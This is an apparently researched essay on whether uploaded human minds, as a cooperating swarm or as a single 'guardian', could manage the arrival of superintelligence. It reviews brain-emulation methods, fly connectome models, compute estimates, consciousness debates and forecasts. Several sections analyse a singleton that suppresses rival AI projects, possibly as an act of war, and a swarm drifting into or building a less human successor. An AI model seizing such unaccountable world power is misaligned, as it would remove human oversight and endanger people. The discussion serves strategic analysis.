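# Swarms of Uploaded Humans and a Single Upload as World Guardian: Feasibility and Risks

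## The two proposals and where they come from

An upload is a particular human mind running as software, made by copying the structure and workings of a brain. Nobody has made one yet. Since the 1990s, a small group of writers has asked what uploads might do in a world about to get superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Two of the answers give uploads the central role. In the first, the superintelligence is a swarm of many uploads, copied from one person or several, working together as one system. In the second, a single upload acts as the world's guardian and stops anyone from building another superintelligence.

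*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) describes each proposal in one sentence, in a list of seven ways to make humans part of an AI system. The list also includes brains linked through neural interfaces, genetic modification for intelligence, and nation-states that gradually turn into AIs.

The three authors had doubts about both proposals. A superintelligent swarm, they wrote, would have to avoid evolving into something more effective and less human "for some unknown reason". So the swarm proposal depends on a condition for which they could offer no mechanism. Elsewhere they describe the guardian as an "AI king" that runs faster than ordinary people on all the hardware available, an idea they call controversial on technical, political and moral grounds. A more basic doubt applies to most of the list, because uploading is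 "still far away, if possible at all".

Their closing discussion doesn't quite fit with this. They say that humanity lacks the technology for uploading, yet they list research on "human uploads or human-mind models" among the five approaches that look safest to scale up to the whole world. They probably have mainly human-mind models in mind, since these could fall well short of uploads.

### What counts as an upload

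Whole brain emulation is the technology that would produce uploads. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford University, describe scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier compared this to porting software to a new machine in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). A programmer who knows the language can port a program without understanding how it does its job. Hanson supposed that someone with a good model of each small unit of the brain, and a record of how the units connect, could likewise copy the whole brain while knowing almost nothing about how thought works.

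A great deal then depends on what exactly the copy reproduces. A simulation, as Sandberg and Bostrom use the word, mimics a system's outward results. An emulation mimics the internal causes that produce those results, at some suitable level of detail. They also give a formal version. Take a system whose state x changes by a rule f and which gives outputs by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

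Here I is the input and O is the output. A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first only if F also equals f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. This condition rules out systems whose outputs match only because someone chose G cleverly.

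The strict version is too strict for brains, as the roadmap acknowledges in the same footnote. Brains are probably chaotic, so two copies that start in slightly different states will diverge. It suggests a looser standard, under which the copy's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. An upload that meets this standard would do something the person might well have done, but not necessarily what the person would have done.

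*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. A true emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The model falls short because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A program that learns to behave like a person from records of behaviour is called an imitation model.

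This matters in practice for both proposals. The argument for trusting an upload is that it wants what the person wanted, for the same reasons. A guardian would also spend much of its time on situations that no diary covers. Even a true emulation might not be good enough. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate, measurable quantity, so a model can qualify as an emulation and still be a poor likeness of its original.

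### Superintelligence and singleton

The usual account of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name. His definition, which the study notes *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reproduce, covers any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. A companion set of notes, *Superintelligence 5*, sets out the three forms he distinguished:

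- Speed: the system does what a human mind does, only faster, like an upload that gets through a year of reading in a day.
- Collective: many smaller intellects work together, as the members of a company or an academic field already do on a modest scale.
- Quality: the system does intellectual work that people cannot do at all, much as people do work that other animals cannot.

The forms of superintelligence suit different tasks. In an example from the same notes, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner. A swarm would be a collective superintelligence, and also a speed superintelligence if it ran on fast hardware. Turchin and colleagues expect a ruling upload, as in the guardian proposal, to get most of its power from the speed of its hardware and little from improving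 itself.

Either proposal could lead to a mind of higher quality than a human one, though neither aims to build it. Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others, and a large body of fast, able researchers might well design a better mind than their own. This possibility underlies his worry about a "second transition", in which a stronger AI that no longer needs anything human later appears in a world that already has uploads. Turchin and colleagues wrote that any system with humans inside it would need an "AI police" to prevent such a transition, so a swarm would have to take on some of the guardian's work by policing itself.

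Bostrom also supplied the term "singleton" for the kind of power a guardian would hold. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. One of Bostrom's examples is a "transcending upload", an uploaded mind that has been enhanced to superintelligence and goes on to dominate the world.

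A singleton can contain many independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does, so a swarm might form one as easily as a single upload. A guardian would need the first of the two powers almost by definition, at least against rival AIs. How much of the second it would need is less clear, and depends on how much of ordinary life an authority has to control to keep people from building an AI in secret.

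### Why one safe AI is not enough

Even if a laboratory in the United States builds an AI that reliably does what it should, a laboratory in China could still build one that does not. Turchin and colleagues organise their survey around this problem, separating local solutions from global ones. Local solutions affect one AI, and include alignment (giving the system the right goals) and boxing (confining it). Global solutions, such as a worldwide ban or using the first superintelligence to prevent the rest, affect every AI that anyone might build. They name two ways for a local solution to become global. An outside mechanism, such as an international agreement, can spread it, or the first AI built on it can become the only global power, known as a singleton.

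The problem is more serious because there are many possible builders. In 2019 the same authors estimated that there were about 100 AI teams, to within a factor of ten, and that about ten large companies did most of the research. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, had already argued that many projects may be unable or unwilling to make the investments needed for robust control of an AI. He found four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the risk from a fast takeoff, which is a rapid climb from modest to vastly superhuman ability: international coordination, a sovereign AI that acts on its own, a human project empowered by AI, and some other decisive technological advantage. An upload guardian would resemble a sovereign AI if it acted on its own judgement, but would be more like a human project empowered by AI if it followed a government's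 orders.

The guardian is both a local and a global solution, because it provides a reason to trust the upload and a means of stopping everyone else. But it shares the drawbacks of every plan in which the first AI suppresses the others. Turchin and colleagues point out that an AI that shuts down an AI project in another country may be committing an act of war, and that rivals who saw someone deliberately building such an AI might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. A swarm is only a local solution until it polices the rest of the world, because even if all its members were decent people, a rival laboratory could still build something that overwhelms them.

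Another answer involves no uploads. In 2019 Turchin and colleagues rejected preventing advanced AI altogether. They thought it unethical, because people would forgo the benefits, and ineffective, because of the pressure to build AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has since come to nearly the opposite view. Its *Summary* (2026) of its work on AI governance presents only one trajectory as free of unacceptable levels of catastrophic harm. In that trajectory, countries work together on an "off switch", a way to monitor and restrict AI projects everywhere, and then probably use it to stop work on the most advanced AI for a long time. Countries would jointly do the job that the second proposal gives to an upload. Both approaches need worldwide monitoring, which would be very hard, but the guardian also requires advances in neuroscience.

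### The lineage of the ideas

Hanson started the discussion in 1994 by asking what would happen to wages and population if uploads came before other human-level AI and anyone could copy them cheaply. The roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom broke uploading down into technical requirements. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, added the idea of groups of related uploads whose members accept deletion for the group's shared aims. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, described a limited AI that watches the world and delays more dangerous AI, which is essentially the guardian role. He brought the idea into the academic literature with *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). Bostrom's 2014 book contributed the three forms of superintelligence and the second transition. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) expanded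 his essay into a book about an economy in which one emulation is trained for a job and copied a million times. Turchin proposed an upload for Goertzel's guardian role in *First human upload as AI Nanny*, a working draft from about 2017.

This history explains some of the weak points. The swarm began as Hanson's forecast of what competition would do to a society of uploads, not as a way to keep AI safe. He advised people to accept the uploads, or at worst tax them, because he expected total wealth to rise. When Turchin and colleagues listed the swarm as a safety solution, they cited Hanson's book and a review of it, but not Shulman's paper. The omission matters because Shulman had partly explained why a swarm might stay as it was. Its members could consent to being deleted and replaced by fresh copies before their values had time to drift. His scheme addresses drift within the swarm but does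 less to explain why the swarm would never choose to build a successor.

The guardian proposal builds on Goertzel's idea of an AI nanny. Goertzel thought that an AI built by closely emulating the brain might be one of the harder kinds to turn into a nanny, because its designers would understand little of what was going on inside it. Turchin chose that kind anyway, arguing that people understand human minds and their typical failures better than any alien design. Yet he conceded that uploading was lagging, and he doubted that the first guardian would be an upload in the strict sense. He thought the most plausible routes were a functional model of the human mind, or a group of people with narrow AI tools, probably inside an agency such as the US National Security Agency.

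Interest in uploading has also come from a fairly narrow circle. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey in which Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Whole brain emulation was picked by 46% of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence, but by none of the respondents from the hundred most cited authors in AI.

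### What each proposal needs

Both proposals need an upload faithful enough to preserve a person's judgement and values as well as their skills, and they need it before anyone reaches superhuman AI by another route. For the upload to be safe to run, the person must be sane and trustworthy at the start and remain so while being copied, sped up and given much more power.

Together, the swarm's members must also outperform any individual by a wide margin, or they are only a large workforce. They must stay united as their experiences diverge, and they must not become or build something less human. The guardian doesn't need most of this if it runs as one mind or a few copies. But it must be able to see every serious AI project on Earth and stop those projects over the resistance of companies and governments. It also needs a selection procedure that people will accept, because a guardian is a copy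 of one person, while a swarm can draw on several, and someone must have the authority to choose that person.

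## How a brain would be turned into software, and how far the work has got

To make an upload, researchers would record what the neurons do while the brain is alive, map how they connect once it is dead, and use both sets of data to build a model that runs on a computer. Zanichelli and colleagues, who organise their review of the field around these three steps, report large advances in all of them since Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap in 2008. Still, nobody has finished all three for any animal, including the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons.

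The steps depend on one another. A wiring map alone leaves most of the model's settings unknown, because neurons with similar connections can behave quite differently. Recordings show that a neuron fired, but without a wiring map they don't show which of its many inputs made it fire.

### Recording activity in living tissue

Neurons signal mainly by spikes, which are electrical pulses lasting about a millisecond. Electrodes in the brain register spikes with millisecond precision, but they usually record only hundreds to a few thousand cells, and inserting them damages tissue. The main alternative is to engineer an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when they fire, and then film them through a microscope. Calcium imaging, the usual version, has recorded about a million neurons in the mouse cortex (the brain's outer layer), but the glow changes too slowly to show individual spikes in many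 types of neuron. A newer version, which tracks voltage directly, has recorded 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish at over 200 frames per second, though with data from only one fish.

No experiment has yet captured more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, the threshold that Zanichelli and colleagues set for a "whole brain". Recordings of larval zebrafish come closest, at roughly 80%, but mostly at about one frame per second. Worms have few neurons, but Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that the best recordings cover about half of them when the worm is immobilised and less than a third when it crawls. The crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that no current algorithm can follow.

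The prospects are much worse in humans. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres in a mouse. Optical recording in a person would also require genetically modifying their neurons. Surgeons have recorded up to about 100 human neurons at once from a single probe, typically for 10 to 20 minutes during an operation. Schons calculates that sampling all 86 billion neurons 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion readings per second. The best optical recordings he cites sample a million cells about 20 times a second, producing about 20 million readings per second. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording a whole human brain neuron by neuron may never be possible.

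This is a serious gap, because modellers use recordings both to set the values that a wiring map doesn't provide and to check the finished model. For a human brain, they would need a substitute for both uses. The usual plan is to learn in small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry predict its behaviour, and then apply those rules to a human wiring map. There is some encouraging evidence for this approach. Holler and colleagues (2021) combined electrical measurements with electron microscopy in slices of mouse cortex, and found that the size of a synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another) reliably predicts its strength. But strength is only one of the properties that modellers would need to predict.

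Even complete recordings might not be enough, since two neurons can fire together without either one driving the other. To find out which neurons influence which, experimenters switch chosen cells on or off with light and watch the rest. Testing every pair of the fly brain's 140,000 neurons would be infeasible, but only about 0.01% of the pairs form synapses. If the wiring map predicts influence well, researchers could test about 10,000 times fewer pairs. Nobody can run such experiments on single cells in a living person.

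### Mapping the wiring of preserved tissue

The second step produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which others. Technicians fix the dead brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The slices have to be this thin because the finest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

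This method destroys the brain, so an upload made this way could come only from someone who had died. Anyone checking the upload could compare it only with whatever tests and recordings the person had left behind, not with the living original.

Correcting the tracing software's errors has been the slowest part of the work. The software may split one neuron into several or merge several into one, and a single bad merge can give a neuron thousands of connections it never had. Schons estimates that checking takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. Checking may soon get faster. A tracing system called PATHFINDER raised checking throughput 84-fold on high-quality images, and Zanichelli and colleagues think it will be a major advance if it works as well on other data. Another technique, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with a polymer so that ordinary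 light microscopes can resolve synapses. It also lets researchers stain particular proteins, whereas electron microscope images are grey and show little of a cell's chemistry.

Complete maps exist only for small animals. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of the male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, made with the HHMI Janelia research campus and other partners. It is the largest brain map so far, with over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. It covers the brain and the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, which carries commands to the muscles. An earlier map, published in *Nature* in June 2026 and described in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, also traces how the fly's nervous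 system interacts with the rest of its body.

In mammals, researchers have mapped much smaller fractions of the brain. The largest dense map of mouse tissue covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or about 0.2% of the brain. It contains around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but people have fully checked only about 1,700 of the neurons. The researchers had recorded activity in the same tissue while the mouse was alive, which makes the data unusually useful for studying how structure relates to function.

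The human record is also about one cubic millimetre, from temporal cortex that surgeons removed during an epilepsy operation. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it, and the original release included 104 fully checked cells. The sample is about 0.00007% of a brain of 1.4 million cubic millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues give this figure in their text, but one of their tables has 0.000001%, which is too small by a factor of about 70.

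Photographing a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of images (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes). The world's total storage capacity was around 16 zettabytes in 2025. Compression has already shrunk such images by up to 128 times, which would reduce the total to about 16 to 22 exabytes (an exabyte is a thousandth of a zettabyte). A project could also discard images after tracing the neurons in them. Collecting and tracing the images looks harder than storing them.

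### Fitting a model that runs

The simplest widely used model of a spiking neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It treats the cell's membrane as an electrical circuit that stores charge and slowly leaks it. If V is the voltage across the membrane, then

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I(t)

Here V_rest is the voltage at rest, I(t) is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ is a time constant that sets how fast the charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and V drops back to a reset value. Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, the threshold is 10 millivolts above rest, and the voltage resets to rest. A steady current that would eventually raise the voltage by 15 millivolts then makes the neuron spike every 22 milliseconds, while one that would raise it by only 9 millivolts never makes it spike.

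The connectome enters through the current. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes it as a matrix in which the entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if neuron j inhibits its targets. A simple model then sets

I_i(t) = w Σ_j A_ij s_j(t − d)

where s_j is the brief pulse that follows each spike of neuron j, d is a delay, and w converts a number of synapses into an amount of current.

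Only A comes from the wiring map. A single w for the whole brain is a crude assumption because real synapses differ in strength, and a single d is crude too. Each neuron's own τ, R and threshold depend on its ion channels, the proteins that let charged particles through the membrane, and a standard map doesn't show them. Neuromodulators are missing as well. These are chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how neurons respond, sometimes across a whole circuit.

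The map also lacks the rules by which connections change with experience. Under one commonly modelled rule, a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. A model without a rule for lasting change can't form new memories, so it would be a poor candidate for guardian even if it preserved the old ones well.

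Modellers take some of the missing values from published experiments and tune the rest until the model's activity resembles recordings. But quite different values can produce much the same activity, so a model might pass every available test and still go wrong in a new situation.

Researchers can get around the shortage of recordings by training the model to do the real circuit's job. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) kept the wiring of about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system fixed and adjusted the unknown values until the network could detect motion in film clips. The simulated cells then showed several response patterns that experimenters had already found in real flies. This worked because the researchers knew what the circuit was for, but nobody could write down a comparable task for a whole person.

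### What the fly models have shown

The best evidence that wiring carries much of the necessary information comes from Shiu and colleagues (2024), who modelled most of an adult fly's brain with about 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and over 50 million synapses. Every neuron had the same electrical properties. The only value they fitted was w, the strength of a single synapse, which they chose so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second drove a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

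They then activated taste neurons and touch-sensitive antennal neurons in the model and compared the results with real flies. Some comparisons used recordings of neural activity. In others, experimenters silenced or activated particular neurons in living flies to see whether feeding or grooming changed as the model predicted. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Philip Shiu, report that the model was right on 91% of 164 predictions. It also led to the discovery that one little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

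This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but the tests focused on two circuits that biologists already understood well, and the researchers had tuned w on one of them. Unlike neurons in a living brain, the simulated neurons were silent until stimulated. The model had no learning and almost no neuromodulation, and it did not simulate flight, courtship or memory.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a model of a fly brain to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and that the body moves in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* says that the brain's own circuits drove several distinct behaviours. It also says that the earlier model, which had no body, predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy,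 compared with 91% in the 2025 report.

The company's own technical account is more careful. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and presents it as an early attempt to have a brain model steer a simulated body. The demonstration built on Shiu's model, so it presumably shares many of that model's simplifications. By Schons's standard it would not yet be an emulation. He thinks that any viable one needs accurate wiring and activity, some cells other than neurons, modulatory systems such as hormones, and connections that change with use, and he knows of no model that has them all. (Shiu holds equity in Eon, as the 2025 report discloses.)

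The September map prompted many hobby projects in which fly connectomes appeared to play video games. Mineault responded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation through the connectome to movement. One project played the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its developer said that it was overtrained on a single track and did not generalise to others. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or altered the connectome's own values by training, so the fly's wiring contributed little to the results. Mineault was writing about these projects, not Eon, but his criterion of a working sensorimotor loop in an intact connectome is sensible for any claim to have uploaded an animal. He considers achieving this an open research problem.

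Flies are also a favourable case because their brains are much alike from one fly to the next and, as Mineault notes, the wiring largely drives function. In the mammalian cortex, function depends much more on learning. A method that reproduces a fly's feeding reflex with one shared synaptic strength could miss most of what distinguishes one person from another.

### From mouse cortex to a human-sized simulation

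Without a full mammalian connectome, modellers have had to make up much of the wiring. The Blue Brain Project's largest recent model covers 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. An algorithm placed connections where the branches of computer-generated neurons came close together, and then removed many of them to match measured densities. The model reproduced some patterns of activity from live animals. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that wiring of this kind is realistic only in a statistical sense. Statistical realism may be enough for studying how cortex works in general, but not for an upload, because a person's memories presumably depend on their particular connections.

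The same problem affects the largest simulation so far. Lu and colleagues (2024), at Fudan University, simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). They estimated the wiring from brain scans, including an MRI scan that Schons says was of one author's brain. Each cell of the scan was a cube three millimetres wide, which would hold about two million neurons on average. The simulated neurons averaged about 600 synapses each, which Schons estimates is five to ten times fewer than real neurons have.

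To tune the model, the researchers compared its output with MRI measurements of brain activity in people looking at images. The correlation was 0.75 across the cortex. A version trained to predict how participants would rate the images emotionally reached a correlation of 0.655 with their actual ratings. These results are hard to interpret because the MRI measurements average over huge numbers of neurons, and many different circuits could produce the same measurements. The simulation ran 65 to about 120 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. At the slowest rate, the five minutes of brain time that Schons reports would have taken about ten hours. Lu and colleagues showed that a computer can hold and update this many simple neurons, but their model lacked the fine detail needed for an upload of the author.

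### The hardware for one upload

Schons estimates that running one human brain with the simplest simulated neurons would take about 20,000 modern GPUs. Together they would need to perform about 10 exaFLOP/s (10 billion billion arithmetic operations per second) and hold 1 to 3 petabytes (1 to 3 million gigabytes) of working memory. A mouse brain would need about 20 GPUs.

The processing estimate is uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need at most about a third of an exaFLOP/s, compared with 1 exaFLOP/s for a comparable model in the 2008 roadmap. The memory estimates are closer. At the 2025 report's 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, the total would be 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, compared with 8 petabytes in the roadmap. Simulating bodies and surroundings would add little processing,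 since Sandberg and Bostrom expected a convincing virtual environment to need less than a thousandth of an exaFLOP/s.

The main limit is moving data, so the uncertainty about processing matters less than it seems. Simulators usually update every neuron and synapse about every 0.1 milliseconds. Reading 1 to 3 petabytes at each step would mean moving 10 to 30 exabytes per second, or 0.5 to 1.5 petabytes per second for each of the 20,000 GPUs, far more than any current chip can handle. Spikes must also travel between GPUs, since a neuron on one chip may send signals to neurons on hundreds of others. Schons attributes most of the Fudan model's slowness to this traffic. The model's GPUs spent much of their time waiting for messages from one another.

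Faster processors alone don't fix this. Every two years over the past two decades, peak processing speed has grown about threefold, but memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Engineers call the resulting bottleneck the memory wall. Software that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives could cut the computing load roughly a hundredfold or more. Some brain-inspired chips already work this way, including those in Intel's Hala Point system, which has about 1.15 billion artificial neurons. The savings shrink when many neurons fire at once, and detailed neuron models are hard to run this way because their voltages change continuously.

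More biological detail would raise the bill steeply. Sandberg and Bostrom ranked possible emulations by level of detail and estimated what each would take for a human brain in real time:

| Level | What the model adds | Memory (petabytes) | Operations per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and changing synapses | 8 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and modulation within parts of each neuron | 10 | 10²² |
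| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 1,000 | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins and gene activity | 10,000 | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 100,000 | 10²⁷ |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹¹ | 10⁴³ |

Most experts at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough. Two thought early emulations might need elements of level 8 or 9. John Fiala, a participant, argued that capturing a specific individual would take at least level 4, and that capturing everything the brain's chemistry contributes would probably take level 6 or deeper. Level 6 needs ten million times as much processing as level 4.

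Some of the increase comes from cautious assumptions. At level 5 the roadmap divides the brain into 10¹⁵ compartments, or about 10,000 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a model with five compartments per neuron, and conclude that a cluster about as capable as xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 GPUs, might run a human brain at that level of detail if the links between chips could keep up. No experiment has yet shown whether five compartments are enough. Their model also leaves out neuromodulation and long-term learning, so a complete upload would need more computing power than the model does.

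Whole brain emulation assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that at some level of detail, finer processes affect larger ones only through a few summary quantities. Computers have this property, so a programmer can emulate an old machine by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack it, and Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge in their roadmap that if brains also lacked it, whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

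### Generic emulations and particular people

A successful human emulation might not reproduce a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a species-generic emulation, which shows the full range of typical human behaviour and can learn, from an individual emulation, whose activity resembles one brain more than any other. It would keep most of the original's memories and skills.

Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains. One volunteer might provide a little recorded activity and another a block of mapped tissue, while most of the rules for inferring function from structure might come from animals. Averaging these data would tend to preserve what brains have in common and lose what any one person learned. To emulate a particular person, researchers would need a complete wiring map of that person's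 brain, including good estimates of the strength of every synapse, though they could still take the general rules from other brains.

Early results on combining data from different animals are mixed. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict activity in the visual cortex of mice as they watched films. A core trained on eight mice and then adapted to new animals predicted activity better than networks trained on each mouse separately. But in larval zebrafish, Immer and colleagues (2025) found that training first on two other fish didn't improve predictions for a third. Zanichelli and colleagues caution against reading much into this single attempt. The mouse result suggests that a generic model could be a useful starting point for a personal one, though neither network was an emulation, because both learned from recorded activity without copying the wiring.

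An emulation of a particular person might also need a body like that person's own. Motor skills depend on the length and weight of a person's limbs, and hormones shape temperament, so an upload in a standard body could be clumsy and in some ways out of character. The usual reply is that people keep their memories and personality after losing limbs or organs, and that an emulated brain able to learn could adapt to a new body. This seems persuasive for limbs but less so for hormones, which a simulated body would have to supply in roughly the right amounts.

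The distinction is important for both proposals. The reason to trust an upload is that people know the person it came from, but a generic emulation is not based on any particular person. It might still do useful work in a swarm, but nobody could vouch for its character based on how that person had lived.

### Whether copying the neurons is enough

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts that a connectome, or wiring map, would reproduce a mind. Much of his evidence is chemical. In the worm, neuromodulators act on every mapped neuron and synapse and can switch whole circuits on or off. Drugs can make a person sleepy, calm or prone to hallucinations, probably without altering any connections. Hormones such as testosterone also affect behaviour, and the wiring map leaves them out.

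This is a valid objection to using the connectome alone, and few people building brain models would disagree. Schons includes modulatory systems in his minimum list, and the roadmap covers modulation from level 5 onwards. So the chemical evidence mainly shows that an upload would require more resources than the simplest estimates suggest.

Mandelbaum's deeper doubt is about consciousness. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. A belief, for example, is a state that arises from perception and combines with desires to produce action, and silicon could in principle play that role as well as neurons do. Two leading theories of consciousness fit this view, and each would allow an upload to be conscious. According to one, a mental state is conscious if the person has a further thought about it. According to the other, it is conscious if many other processes,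 such as speech and reasoning, can use it.

The biological theory, which the philosopher Ned Block has defended, would not, because it ties consciousness to the particular electrical and chemical machinery of the brain. One of Block's arguments draws on an experiment in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows. If a cue then picks out a row, they can report three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can report only three or four letters in total. Block infers that people consciously see more than they can report, and therefore that being conscious can't just mean being available for report. Others dispute this reading of the experiment. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is one of the few live options, not that it is true.

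He thinks the best functionalist reply may be that causal roles are still what matter, but that biochemical or even smaller parts of the neuron play some of them. Conscious uploads would then remain possible in principle, but they might need an impractical amount of computation. An emulation that tracked individual molecules would need around 10⁴³ operations per second on the roadmap's figures.

Mandelbaum also argues that a lack of consciousness could make uploads useless for work. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload that felt nothing might want nothing, and without wants it might not even have beliefs. This is the least convincing part of his case. An emulation, by definition, reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, including whatever makes a person start work on a problem. A successful one would speak and act much as the original would, whether or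 not it felt anything. If it did nothing, it would have failed as an emulation, and its builders would notice. Sandberg and Bostrom make the related point that emulations good enough to do a human job don't seem to depend on any strong metaphysical assumptions.

Consciousness would matter far more to the volunteer. Someone who agreed to a destructive scan to become the guardian would be dead, and if the biological theory is true, the system that took over the job would feel nothing.

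## How long uploading would take, and whether it could come before superhuman AI

Both proposals fail if superhuman AI arrives before the first upload, and according to almost every published forecast, it will. Central estimates for the first human emulation range from the late 2040s to about 2125. Most of the earlier dates are for something less than a copy of a particular person.

### How forecasters reached their dates

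Sandberg and Bostrom based their 2008 estimate on when $1 million would buy enough processing for a human brain at each of their levels of detail, if computing kept getting cheaper at its historical rate. In their two main trends, the processing a dollar buys grows tenfold roughly every four years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers. A level 5 model, which includes the ion channels and currents within each neuron, would become affordable in 2033 on the supercomputer trend and 2068 on the other. A "Manhattan project" with $1 billion could afford one in 2022 or 2049. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough.

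The supercomputer trend has already failed. Under that trend, $1 million would have bought 10¹⁸ operations per second, enough for a level 4 model, by 2019. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay by djbinder, a user of the forum LessWrong, puts the H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, at about 67 trillion operations per second of the kind that brain simulations need. Reaching 10¹⁸ would take about 15,000 H100s. To buy that many for $1 million, each would have to cost about $67, but they cost tens of thousands of dollars.

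A bigger problem is that the roadmap's dates cover only hardware. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, names a lack of good experimental data as the main barrier.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to include the other requirements. In his model, emulation arrives when the slowest of three technologies does:

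T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

A computer draws the three dates at random from ranges that Sandberg chose, and repeats this 100,000 times. The hardware date depends on the level of detail required, a budget of between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve for the price of computing that eventually flattens out. Serious work on scanning starts within 30 years and then takes ten years, give or take ten. The neuroscience date has a much wider spread of 30 years, because nobody can tell how hard the problem is before making progress on it.

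The median date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. These figures exclude the 20% of runs in which computers never became good enough. Hanson complained in *Computing cost floor soon* that computing costs in the model approached a permanent floor by about 2040. He was discussing an earlier version, which used different price data and had a median of 2059. In 51% of that version's runs, computers never became good enough.

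Sandberg warned that the model mostly combines his own guesses, so its dates deserve little weight. The model is more useful for thinking about how much warning people would get. If hardware comes last, people should get plenty of warning from working emulations of smaller animals. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could be sudden, and computers might already be powerful enough to run a swarm.

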